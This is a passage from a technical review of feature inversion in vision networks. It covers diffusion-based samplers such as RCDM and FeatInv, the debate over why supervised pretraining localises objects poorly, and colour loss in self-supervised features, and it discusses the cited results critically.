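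For FaceNet, a face recognition network, Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The samples' variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, and pose varied more in the deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that identifies people. Glasses stayed constant at every layer. When they edited glasses in the images, FaceNet's output changed considerably. This makes it much more likely that the features record glasses, since constancy alone could mean that glasses are predictable from the rest of the face.

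### How RCDM works

PixelCNN++ was mostly limited to small images. Bordes and colleagues built the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM) from an existing diffusion model, ADM. RCDM produces images 256 pixels wide and needs no separate autoencoder.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In each training step, the researcher adds a random amount of noise $\epsilon$ to a photograph $x$ and gives the generator the noisy image $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the photograph's features $h = f(x)$. The generator predicts the noise, and training lowers the squared error:

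$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, h) - \epsilon\|^2$$

To sample an image, the researcher starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, with $h$ fixed throughout. Different random noise leads to different images.

Squared error made the trained decoder return a blurred average, but it works for the generator because the generator removes noise in steps. It predicts an average at every step, and fewer candidates remain plausible as the image gets cleaner. In the two-pixel example, suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 10 has left the first pixel brighter than the second by 5. The original is then $(8,2)$ with a probability of 57%, and the best guess is still close to the average, at about $(5.4, 4.6)$. If the difference is still 5 once the noise level has dropped to 2, the probability of $(8,2)$ is over 99.9%, so the best guess is almost exactly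 $(8,2)$.

#### Feeding in the features

A fully connected layer reduces ResNet-50's 2,048 pooled features to 512 numbers, and these go into conditional batch normalisation layers throughout the generator. Such a layer rescales each channel $c$ to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies and shifts it by amounts that depend on the features:

$$a'_c = \gamma_c(h)\,\frac{a_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \beta_c(h)$$

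Here $a_c$ is a value in the channel, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are learned functions. The same scale and shift apply at every position in the image, so the generator must produce the layout from numbers that are not tied to any position.

The linear reduction from 2,048 numbers to 512 could also lose information, because it maps many different inputs to the same output. Any details lost this way would vary across the samples as if the encoder had dropped them. Bordes and colleagues also tried feeding the features in through ADM's own mechanism for class labels, again after a linear reduction, and saw no clear difference. Measuring the full 2,048 features of the finished samples gives better evidence of whether the reduction matters.

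#### No labels and no classifier guidance

ADM can use classifier guidance, which uses a classifier's gradient to steer each sampling step towards a chosen class. Bordes and colleagues did not use guidance, and they trained the generator without labels. They wanted a tool for networks that train without labels, and guidance needs a classifier that works on noisy images, which would have required compute-intensive retraining. Guidance would also weaken the evidence, because if it pushed every sample towards a typical flamingo, the typical features of flamingos would stay constant whether or not the encoder had recorded them.

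#### One generator for each encoder

A given position in a feature vector, such as the tenth number, has no shared meaning across encoders, so a generator trained on SimCLR's features can't be used with another method's. Bordes and colleagues trained a new RCDM for every encoder, and separate ones for the backbone and the projector of the same network.

It is still normal to train a separate generator for each encoder. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) trained three generators for three encoders, at about 1.16 million training steps each. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) used one encoder but trained a separate generator for each of two datasets, churches and faces. When two encoders are compared this way, differences between their samples may therefore come partly from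 the generators.

Reconstruction quality also depends on the images used to train the RCDM. An RCDM trained on ImageNet did badly on colour-coded maps that label each region of a street scene. Bordes and colleagues kept the same encoder, trained a new RCDM on such maps, and got almost exact reconstructions, so the features had contained the necessary information.

Another difficulty for RCDM is that the training set usually contains only one photograph for each exact feature vector. A generator that memorised these pairs would show no variety, so RCDM has to learn variety from photographs with similar features. Bordes and colleagues compared the samples with the nearest training photographs and found that the samples were new images.

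### Testing whether the samples are faithful

To test RCDM, Bordes and colleagues generated images from the features of ImageNet validation photographs and ran the generated images back through the encoder. They then ranked the 50,000 validation photographs by how close their features were to those of each generated image. A rank of 1 means that the closest photograph is the one whose features produced the image. The mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the rank, so a few very bad cases affect it less than they would affect the mean rank. Dino, SwAV and Barlow Twins are self-supervised methods, like SimCLR.

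| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dino | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

The samples nearly always retrieve the right photograph for the self-supervised encoders. For the supervised encoder, a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 implies that the right photograph ranked first for between 38% and 69% of the samples.

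The generator for the supervised encoder may be less accurate, but a sample's rank also depends on how far apart the features are. A sample that misses its target by a small distance still ranks first if the other photographs are far away, and ranks lower if several are closer than that. Bordes and colleagues prefer the spacing explanation because supervised training draws photographs of one class together. As indirect support, they point out that tiny adversarial changes to a photograph can move its supervised features into another class, while its self-supervised features are more stable.

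The supervised samples match more than the class. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so if the classes were perfectly separated and the samples matched only the class, the average rank would be about 25.

Distances would separate the two explanations better than ranks. For Dino and SimCLR, Bordes and colleagues found that the samples were closer to the target features than any photograph in the ImageNet training set. Making the same comparison for the supervised encoder, with distances scaled by the typical distance within a class, would show whether its generator misses the target features by a larger distance.

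Until then, the variety of the supervised samples is harder to interpret. If the background changes from one sample to the next, the encoder may have discarded it, or may have recorded it in feature differences smaller than the generator's error. The background has little effect on the features in either case, but in the second they still contain information about it.

Variety can also come entirely from how the generator was trained. IC-GAN, an earlier generator conditioned on the same kind of features, learns to produce images from a neighbourhood of up to 50 similar photographs. Given the same SwAV features as RCDM, it produced images that were more varied but also further from the target features, so their variety does not show what SwAV had lost.

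### Conditioning on the feature map

Pooling loses the position of features, so *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) conditions its generator on the last feature map before pooling. The generator then receives the features of each region in the right place.

FeatInv uses a frozen copy of MiniSD, a small version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. For a ResNet-50, it enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of features to 32 × 32 by interpolation, and a small convolutional network reduces the 2,048 channels to 320. The result goes into a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model whose outputs are added to those of the frozen original. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs, and each combination of encoder and layer again needs its own model.

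Neukirch and colleagues inverted 10,000 ImageNet photographs for three classifiers: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and SwinV2 (a vision transformer). They compared the samples with the originals by measuring the cosine similarity between their feature maps (1 means the vectors point the same way) and how often the classifier's top prediction was the same. As a control, they trained versions that received only the pooled vector, copied to every position.

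| Classifier | Cosine similarity, map | Cosine similarity, pooled | Same top prediction, map | Same top prediction, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 81% | 23% |

The map gives much better results, but the pooled control makes pooling seem to lose more than it does. ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the pooled vector alone, so any image that matched the vector would get the same prediction. A rate of 22% means the generator failed to use the vector. The pooled version also relied far more on MiniSD's generic text prompt, and its images didn't look natural without strong text guidance. RCDM did much better with pooled features, although its score is not directly comparable.

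Even with the map, a similarity of 0.40 to 0.61 is far too low for the images to count as pre-images. Matching predictions are also a modest test, because ResNet-50 recognised the class in 68% of the images when Neukirch and colleagues gave MiniSD only the class name.

The ConvNeXt and SwinV2 samples were close to the originals in colour and fine detail, while the ResNet-50 samples had the right layout but often the wrong colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the features themselves. Architecture is not the only possible cause, because ConvNeXt and SwinV2 had also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, and the three networks took inputs of different sizes, from 224 to 384 pixels wide. Larger inputs leave a finer grid at the last layer.

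The samples also often keep the original prediction when other networks classify them. For samples made from ResNet-50's features, this happened 60% of the time with ConvNeXt and 65% with SwinV2, about the same as with ResNet-50 itself. Images optimised directly to match a late layer often fail this test. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes earlier work in which neither people nor other networks could recognise such images well. Diffusion samplers are designed to exclude these images, so they show only the natural-looking part of the pre-image set.

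Neukirch and colleagues believed their model was the first to produce realistic samples from a spatial feature map. *DIA Diffusion based Inverse Network Attack on Collaborative Inference* (2024) had already used a diffusion model to reconstruct inputs from intermediate feature maps, as an attack on privacy. Not every inversion method that uses a diffusion model is a sampler, however. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) searched for the one input to a diffusion model whose output matched the target features, which gives a single image per run.

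Some more recent image generators use an encoder's features internally and can also reconstruct images from those features. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) trained a generator that predicts the features of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, as it forms an image. When given a photograph's real features instead of predicting them, the better of two versions reconstructed the photograph with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 16.86 decibels. That corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 14% of the full brightness range.

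Pixel scores of this kind penalize samplers. In the two-pixel example, a perfect sampler has twice the average squared error of the decoder's $(5,5)$. This factor of two holds in general, so a perfect sampler scores about 3 decibels worse than the best possible decoder, even though the sampler reveals more about the features.

*REPA-G* (2026) steers a trained generator towards given features while it produces an image, without further training. The method matched the target features closely only with generators whose training had already aligned their internal features with those of an encoder, and it failed with an ordinary generator of the same type. The researchers used a separately trained generator for each of three encoders.

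## Tracing poor object localisation to supervised pretraining

Around 2020, networks pretrained without labels began to beat supervised ones at object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a photograph and naming it. Zhao and colleagues cite an early result in which MoCo, a contrastive method, scored 46.6 on a standard detection test, compared with 42.4 for supervised pretraining. This was surprising because people had spent years labelling ImageNet, and the labels seemed to be doing harm. Zhao and colleagues used feature inversion to look for the reason, then designed a training method to fix the problem they thought they had found.

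### Badly placed boxes

Zhao and colleagues pretrained two ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with the same kinds of augmentation. One learned from class labels and the other learned with MoCo-v2, an improved version of MoCo. They put each network into a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, and fine-tuned all the layers on PASCAL VOC07, a dataset with 20 kinds of object.

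Detection scores depend on how closely a predicted box has to fit the true one. The usual measure of fit is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. AP50 counts a box as correct if this overlap is at least 50%, AP75 requires 75%, and AP averages the scores over thresholds from 50% to 95%. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the detector puts a box of the same size 10 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low, the two boxes share 8,100 pixels and together cover 11,900. The overlap is 68%, so the prediction is correct for AP50 and wrong for AP75.

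| Pretraining | AP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 46.2 | 76.8 | 48.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 52.7 |

The two detectors did equally well when a rough box was enough, but the one with supervised pretraining fell behind when the box had to fit tightly.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues sorted the detectors' mistakes into four groups: badly placed boxes, confusion with a similar kind of object, confusion with a dissimilar kind, and boxes around background. For each kind of object, they examined only the highest-ranked predictions, taking as many as there were real objects of that kind. Badly placed boxes made up a larger share of the mistakes after supervised pretraining.

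The charts show each type of error as a share of all errors, so a detector that rarely confuses one kind of object with another will have a larger share of badly placed boxes even if it places them no worse. Supervised networks are good at telling objects apart. The AP75 scores are better evidence of poor localisation, because a supervised detector that was only worse at naming objects would have scored lower on AP50 too.

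### Missing regions in the reconstructions

Zhao and colleagues then inverted the pretrained networks' last feature map with the deep image prior. For three contrastive networks (MoCo, SimCLR and the earlier InstDisc), the reconstructions covered the whole picture, with objects at the right size and in the right place. The supervised network's reconstructions were missing large regions. Zhao and colleagues concluded that its features mainly record the parts of an object most useful for classifying it, and that a detector built on them may be unable to find the object's full outline.

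They also measured the difference on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, one from each class. The average perceptual distance between reconstruction and original was 5.59 for MoCo, 13% lower than the supervised network's 6.43. They computed the distance with SqueezeNet, a small classifier that was also trained on ImageNet labels, so this choice probably didn't favour MoCo.

However, an average over whole images doesn't show where the supervised reconstructions went wrong. The claim about missing regions rests on the example pictures. ImageNet supplies object boxes for its validation photographs, so the distance could have been measured separately inside and outside each object. If the supervised network had lost only the background, its average distance would still be higher, but the object's outline would be intact and the explanation for the poor localisation would fail.

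The paper also doesn't report how closely the reconstructions' features matched their targets. The search ran for 3,000 steps on each network, but it may have been harder for the supervised one. If so, the search rather than the features would explain some of the missing content. Ericsson and colleagues later used the same protocol, with the same layer and number of steps, to examine the networks in their comparison.

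Two later papers on finding objects support the general picture without using inversion. *Unsupervised Object Localization with Representer Point Selection* (2023) used frozen networks to locate objects and reported that a supervised ResNet-50 responded only to the most prominent features, whereas MoCo-v2 covered the object more completely. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (2021) found a similar difference in vision transformers. With a supervised transformer, its method correctly boxed an object in only 16.9% of images, far fewer than with one trained by DINO. The paper adds that DINO's stronger augmentations, rather than its loss, could be responsible, and the same doubt applies to many comparisons of this kind.

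### Why class labels might cause the loss

The proposed explanation is based on the difference between the two losses. A network trained only to classify images may need just the beak and neck to identify a flamingo, whereas a contrastive network can also use the legs and the water to tell one photograph from another.

Zhao and colleagues call this problem "task misalignment". Classification needs features that ignore differences within a class, but placing a bounding box requires knowing how far a particular flamingo extends. If they are right, labels should not harm localisation as long as training doesn't push the features of same-class images together.

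### Exemplar pretraining

To test the prediction, Zhao and colleagues changed MoCo's loss so that it used labels in a weaker way. MoCo makes two altered views of each photograph $i$. The network being trained turns one view into a vector $q_i$, and a slowly updated copy of the network turns the other into $k_i$. The new method, Exemplar, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i \cdot k_i/\tau) + \sum_{j:\,y_j \neq y_i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\tau)}$$

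where $y_i$ is the class label of photograph $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. The only change from MoCo's loss is the condition $y_j \neq y_i$, which removes photographs of the same class from the sum. MoCo pushes two flamingo photographs apart, ordinary supervised training pulls them together, and Exemplar does neither.

The condition removes only about one in a thousand of the other photographs, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. But those few can matter a lot, because the loss gives more weight to similar images. Suppose other flamingos have a similarity of 0.8 to this one and everything else has a similarity of 0.2. With $\tau = 0.1$, the value that Zhao and colleagues used for Exemplar-v2, each flamingo has $e^{6} \approx 403$ times the weight of a photograph of anything else. Among a million photographs, the thousand flamingos would make up about 29% of the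 sum.

Exemplar-v2 did better than MoCo-v2 on every test in the table. COCO is a larger detection dataset, and Cityscapes tests whether a network can label every pixel of a street scene.

| Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | VOC07 AP | COCO box AP | Cityscapes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.3 | 46.2 | 38.9 | 78.8 |
| MoCo-v2 | 67.5 | 48.5 | 38.7 | 78.6 |
| Exemplar-v2 | 68.9 | 48.8 | 39.4 | 78.8 |

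The gain over MoCo-v2 on VOC07 is only 0.3. Zhao and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, and two of their entries for what appears to be the same supervised setup differ by 0.2, so the gain could be noise. The gain over ordinary supervised pretraining is larger, but MoCo-v2 had already achieved most of it without labels.

#### Faces

In the second test, Zhao and colleagues pretrained networks on a large set of celebrity photographs and fine-tuned them to find five landmarks on each face. The misalignment should be severe here, because a network trained to identify people has to give similar features to photographs of one person in different poses, but the positions of the landmarks depend on the pose. The average error, as a percentage of the distance between the eyes, was 6.3% after supervised pretraining and 5.8% after either MoCo-v2 or Exemplar-v2. It was 24.6% with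 no pretraining, so supervised pretraining still gave most of the benefit.

#### Few-shot recognition

The third test was recognising new classes from very few examples. Zhao and colleagues trained smaller networks on 64 classes, froze them, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish five new classes using one or five labelled images of each.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on the 64 classes | New classes, one image each | New classes, five images each |
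|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.6 | 54.60 ± 0.80 | 74.50 ± 0.65 |
| MoCo-v2 | 75.3 | 52.14 ± 0.73 | 73.30 ± 0.59 |
| Exemplar-v2 | 79.9 | 55.33 ± 0.75 | 77.18 ± 0.61 |

Exemplar's lead over supervised pretraining is clear with five images per class but not with one. MoCo-v2 came last on the new classes, so keeping more detail about each image isn't enough when the new task is also classification. This is the best result for Exemplar itself, because it beat both methods it borrows from.

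#### What Exemplar leaves unexplained

The three tests support the idea that pulling images of the same class together can hurt transfer, but they don't show that the regions missing from the reconstructions caused the poor localisation. Zhao and colleagues don't report inverting the Exemplar network, so it isn't known whether its reconstructions are complete. Exemplar also differs from ordinary supervised training in much more than how it treats images of the same class, since it uses MoCo's loss, slowly updated second network and, in version 2, projector. Comparing Exemplar with MoCo removes these differences, but neither method pulls images of the same class together, so that comparison can't test the explanation either.

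### What survives fine-tuning

A more basic difficulty is that the reconstructions show the features before fine-tuning, while the detection scores come from networks in which fine-tuning had changed every layer. Fine-tuning may restore a region that was missing from the original features.

The detector doesn't use the inverted features in quite the same form either. The version of Faster R-CNN that Zhao and colleagues used on VOC07 proposes boxes from the feature map one stage before the last, and applies the last stage only to the proposed regions. It never computes the last feature map of the whole photograph, which is what the pictures show.

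In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues also argue that transfer depends mainly on low-level and mid-level features, such as textures and parts, rather than on knowledge of object categories. They pretrained networks on very different image collections, including the computer-generated street scenes of Synthia, and fine-tuned all of them on VOC07.

| Pretraining images | Number of images | Label for supervised training | MoCo-v2 AP | Supervised AP |
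|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,281,000 | Object class | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 128,000 | Object class | 45.5 | 42.4 |
| Celebrity faces | 163,000 | Identity | 45.3 | 37.5 |
| Synthia | 365,000 | Class of each pixel | 37.4 | 40.2 |
| COCO | 118,000 | Object boxes | 46.1 | 53.3 |

MoCo-v2 lost 3.2 points when it was trained on faces instead of ImageNet, which is more than the gap between MoCo-v2 and supervised pretraining that the study set out to explain. But the face dataset was also much smaller. Compared with training on a tenth of ImageNet, the difference is only 0.2 points, even though the face dataset has no images of buses or sheep. Training on synthetic images gave much worse results, presumably because their textures and edges differ from those of real photographs.

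This finding seems to conflict with the explanation for the bad boxes, because if fine-tuning mostly reuses low-level and mid-level features, losing content in the last feature map may not matter much. Both can still be true. Changing the pretraining images shows which subject matter is needed but not which layers are, and the last feature map of a contrastive network could be a useful starting point for reasons unrelated to categories.

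The last row of the table shows that labels are not harmful in themselves. Pretraining on COCO's bounding-box labels gave by far the best result, with an AP75 of 59.5. Part of this advantage comes from COCO containing the same kinds of object as VOC07, but the result still fits the claim that the pretraining task should match the new one.

#### Longer supervised training

The supervised network also improved when Zhao and colleagues trained it for longer.

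| Pretraining | VOC07 AP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 90 epochs | 45.4 | 76.3 | 47.0 |
| Supervised, 200 epochs | 46.0 | 76.7 | 48.3 |
| Supervised, 400 epochs | 47.7 | 78.0 | 50.7 |
| Supervised, 800 epochs | 47.6 | 77.5 | 51.0 |
| MoCo-v2, 200 epochs | 48.5 | 76.8 | 52.7 |

At 400 epochs, the gap in AP is down from 2.5 to 0.8. The supervised detector is now ahead on AP50 but still 2.0 points behind on AP75, so what remains of the gap is about precise boxes. (The comparison isn't quite fair to MoCo-v2, which had half as many epochs and would probably also have improved.)

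If supervised pretraining hurts localisation by making the network concentrate on discriminative parts, more training on class labels should have made the boxes worse, but they got better. Longer training may have improved the earlier layers more than it damaged the last one, but testing this would require inverting the features at each stage of training.

#### COCO

On COCO, the supervised network scored 38.9 and MoCo-v2 scored 38.7. Supervised pretraining with fewer augmentations reached 39.3. Even AP75 was nearly equal, at 41.8 for supervised pretraining and 42.0 for MoCo-v2. The same pretrained networks had differed by 3.8 points on VOC07, so whatever the supervised features had lost mattered little on COCO.

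Zhao and colleagues suggest that COCO benefits more than VOC07 from high-level information, which would make up for the supervised network's poor localisation. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning corrected the features, since they fine-tuned for 90,000 steps on COCO and only 9,000 on VOC07. On a larger version of VOC, with more photographs to fine-tune on, the gap between supervised pretraining at 200 epochs and MoCo-v2 was 1.5 points instead of 2.5, which also supports this explanation.

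Poor localisation occurs after self-supervised pretraining too. *Label-Efficient Object Detection via Region Proposal Network Pre-Training* (2022) fine-tuned several pretrained networks on COCO and found that the self-supervised ones also made more localisation errors than classification errors. The paper notes that pretraining usually leaves out the parts of the detector that place boxes, so those parts learn only from the labelled detection data. This would affect localisation with any pretrained backbone, whatever its features contain.

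Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), including two members of Zhao's team, matched pretraining more closely to detection. In *Instance Localization for Self-supervised Detection Pretraining*, they pasted photographs onto backgrounds at various positions and sizes and gave the network the box around each one during pretraining. The network was worse at ImageNet classification but better at detection on VOC and COCO. Pretraining with boxes evidently helps detection, but it could do so even if supervised features had lost nothing.

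### Later tests of the explanation

Zhao argues that supervised pretraining leads to poor object localisation because labels make the features of a class too similar, which loses regions that a detector needs. Later work has mostly tested whether labels make the features too similar.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine losses for supervised training on ImageNet. The losses that gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard loss also separated the classes more and reduced the variation within them, but their frozen features did worse on most new tasks. On a dataset of car models, for example, a linear classifier reached 60.3% accuracy with features from the standard loss and 36.7% with features from cosine softmax. All the networks learned from the same labels, so the worse transfer can't come from the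 labels alone.

Full fine-tuning removed the difference on cars, with both networks reaching 91.3%. Across eight datasets, the standard loss averaged 86.2% and the cosine softmax 85.1%, and most of the remaining gap came from a single dataset of scenes. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the networks differed only in roughly the last third of their layers. Fine-tuning can apparently rebuild late layers that have lost detail, at least for classification. If this also holds for detection, the missing regions in Zhao's reconstructions would poorly predict the final bounding boxes.

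#### The projector as a rival explanation

In *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) argue that MoCo-v2's projector, which ordinary supervised pretraining lacks, explains the difference in transfer between the two better than the presence of labels does. They added a projector between the backbone and the classifier in supervised training and discarded it afterwards, as self-supervised methods do.

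In one test, they pretrained on 652 ImageNet classes, mostly living things, and trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to recognise the other 348 classes, which are man-made objects. In another, they pretrained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned a detector on COCO.

| Pretraining | Epochs | Accuracy on man-made objects | COCO AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100 | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Supervised | 300 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
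| Supervised with projector | 100 | 63.1 | 39.7 |
| Supervised with projector | 300 | 64.1 | 40.7 |
| BYOL | 300 | 62.3 | 39.4 |

With the projector, the supervised network beat BYOL on both tests. BYOL without its projector fell to 39.0% on the man-made objects, so training without labels was not enough to prevent the drop.

Wang and colleagues agree with Zhao that variation within a class is important. They measured it by a ratio,

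$$\phi = \frac{D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average squared distance between the centres of different classes and $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average squared distance from an image to the centre of its own class. A high value means tight, well-separated classes. Adding the projector lowered $\phi$ from 2.03 to 1.12. The dispute is about what preserves the variation. One method in their comparison, SupCon, pulls images of a class together explicitly, which Zhao's account predicts will transfer badly. Its frozen features averaged 80.8% over 12 datasets with a projector and 67.1% without one, compared with 75.9% for ordinary supervised training. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021) had credited the contrastive loss for good transfer in such methods, and Wang and colleagues object that it overlooked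 the projector.

Zhao's results suggest that the projector doesn't fully explain MoCo's advantage in detection. MoCo-v1, which had no projector of this kind, scored 46.6 AP on VOC07, hardly more than the supervised network's 46.2, so most of MoCo-v2's overall lead came with its added projector and stronger augmentations. But MoCo-v1 already scored 1.2 points higher than the supervised network on AP75 and 1.9 points lower on AP50, so its boxes fitted more tightly even though it found fewer objects.

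The table from Wang and colleagues also shows why results on frozen features can't settle a question about detection. Extending ordinary supervised training from 100 to 300 epochs made the classes tighter and the frozen features worse for recognising the man-made objects, as the theory predicts, but the fine-tuned detector did better on COCO.

### Inversion before and after fine-tuning

Inverting a network again after fine-tuning would show whether missing content had returned. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, did something close to this, although they used the inverted images to measure changes in invariance and not as pictures to inspect. Their method has three steps:

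1. Take 500 photographs and record their features at one layer of the pretrained network.
2. For each photograph, search for another image that gives nearly the same features at that layer.
3. Run both sets of images through the same layer of the fine-tuned network and measure how similar the two sets of features are, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

If images whose features match in the pretrained network also have matching features in the fine-tuned network, fine-tuning has kept the pretrained network's invariances. Forgetting is defined as one minus the similarity of the fine-tuned network's features. Swapping the two networks measures learning, meaning invariances that the fine-tuned network has and the pretrained one lacked. If fine-tuning restored a region that the pretrained features had lost, images that differed only in that region would no longer match, and the method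 would count this as forgetting.

Merlin and colleagues applied it to a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. They fine-tuned one copy to classify small photographs and another to reconstruct them. Reconstruction, which needs detail from the whole picture, led to more learning in every layer than classification did. Forgetting also began to rise at layer 3 instead of layer 5. Fine-tuning can therefore change much of what a supervised network's features leave out when the new task needs different information.

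The first layers also changed, even when the new task was classification. A standard similarity measure comparing the two networks' features on ordinary photographs had shown almost no change in these layers. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) likewise found only slight changes in the early layers of a convolutional network fine-tuned on paintings. It used images optimised to activate single channels, which show what each channel responds to rather than what the layer as a whole discards.

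Comparing the same layer before and after fine-tuning can also mislead. Merlin and colleagues found that the invariances of layers 6 to 12 in the pretrained transformer best matched those of layers 4 to 8 after fine-tuning for classification. So information that seems to have appeared or disappeared at one layer may have moved between layers.

These experiments don't cover detection, and each search ran for only 50 steps, so some of the inverted images may have matched their targets poorly. The direct test of Zhao's explanation would be to invert the supervised and MoCo-v2 detectors at several layers after fine-tuning on VOC07. If the supervised detector's missing regions had returned but its boxes were still loose, the missing regions would not be the cause of the loose boxes. If the regions were still missing after fine-tuning on VOC07 but had returned after the longer fine-tuning on COCO,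 where the gap in AP75 nearly vanished, the explanation would be much stronger.

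## Colour loss in self-supervised features

Zhao and colleagues found that contrastive features gave more complete reconstructions than supervised ones. Ericsson and colleagues inverted the 14 networks in their transfer comparison with the same method and got the opposite ranking. The supervised network's reconstructions looked closest to the originals and had cleaner colours.

### Reconstructions from 14 networks

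Ericsson and colleagues also reconstructed images from the last feature map, using 15 recognition datasets that included flowers, food, cars, satellite pictures and chest X-rays. They scored each reconstruction by LPIPS and by the mean squared error in each of the red, green and blue channels. The table also gives each network's linear-probe accuracy on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower.

| Pretraining | LPIPS distance (VGG) | Red error | Green error | Blue error | Flowers accuracy |
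|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.55 | 2,788 | 2,917 | 2,903 | 89.9 |
| InfoMin | 0.60 | 2,592 | 2,403 | 2,594 | 87.2 |
| MoCo-v2 | 0.67 | 3,179 | 2,514 | 2,695 | 90.1 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 0.68 | 3,655 | 2,855 | 3,404 | 92.9 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 0.67 | 3,527 | 3,170 | 3,804 | 94.7 |
| PCL-v1 | 0.81 | 4,598 | 3,954 | 4,141 | 64.7 |
| Average of all 13 self-supervised | 0.70 | 3,594 | 3,034 | 3,435 | 87.3 |

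An error of 2,900 means a typical pixel is off by about 54 on a scale from 0 to 255, so even the better reconstructions are far from exact.

The pattern of errors across the three channels suggests a loss of colour, although the errors also reflect brightness. A grey picture that comes out too dark, for example, is wrong in all three channels but not in hue. On average, the self-supervised networks' errors were 29% higher than the supervised network's in red and 18% higher in blue, but only 4% higher in green. Brightness depends mostly on green, which has a weight of about 59% in the usual conversion to grey, against 30% for red and 11% for blue. If a reconstruction has the right brightness but its red is 10 too high, a green value only about 5 too low is enough to compensate. Features that kept brightness but lost hue would therefore increase the error less in green than in red or blue,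 as the self-supervised features did.

Some self-supervised networks did better on colour than the supervised network. InfoMin, a contrastive method, had lower errors in all three channels. MoCo-v2 had lower errors in green and blue, and a slightly lower average over all three (2,796 against 2,869).

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to give better reconstructions. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.69 with VGG-based perceptual distance, and of −0.56, −0.22 and −0.11 with the colour errors in red, blue and green. With 14 networks, a correlation has to be about 0.53 in size to pass the usual 5% significance test, so there is no good evidence of a trend in blue or green. The supervised network strengthens the correlations because it had both the highest accuracy and the lowest perceptual distance. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published figures are −0.61 for perceptual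 distance and −0.48 for red.

### How augmentation could remove colour

Ericsson and colleagues conjecture that self-supervised networks reconstruct colour badly because their training heavily distorts colours. Zhao and colleagues had also noticed that contrastive networks gave the wrong hues, and they suggested both this cause and the wide range of possible colours.

The standard MoCo-v2 settings could cause features to lose colour information. They may shift the hue of each view of a photograph by up to a tenth of the colour circle. Each view also has a 20% chance of being turned grey, so exactly one view is grey in 32% of pairs. The loss is low only if the grey view and the coloured view have similar features, so training discourages features that depend on colour.

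Researchers accept the loss of colour information because it helps with most tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added colour jitter and random greyscale to cropping and flipping, MoCo-v2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 53.0% to 66.4%, and its detection score on VOC07 rose from 43.2 to 47.7. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers an explanation, in which colour distortion multiplies each channel by a random factor. With the right factors, a crop of a red car door can have the same average colour as a crop of a blue one, so the two differ only in the variation within each crop. Training then makes the features of the two doors more alike, which helps with recognising cars but could make it harder to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

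The comparison of 14 networks can't test the conjecture because all 13 self-supervised networks trained with colour jitter, while the supervised one had only a milder colour change. The effect of the augmentation therefore can't be separated from the effect of training without labels. The differences among the 13 don't help much either. PIRL trained without random greyscale and its colour errors were about average, while InfoMin trained with both jitter and greyscale and had the best colours of all.

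### The warning about colour-dependent tasks

Ericsson and colleagues write that, if their conjecture is right, users should be cautious about applying self-supervised features to tasks where colour is critical. Their transfer results don't support this for flowers, where one would expect colour to matter. Seven of the 13 self-supervised networks beat the supervised network's 89.9% with a linear probe. DeepCluster-v2 did best, at 94.7%, although its colour errors were much higher than the supervised network's. InfoMin reconstructed colour best but reached only 87.2%. On a dataset of 101 dishes, DeepCluster-v2 scored 77.9%, compared with 69.5% for the supervised network.

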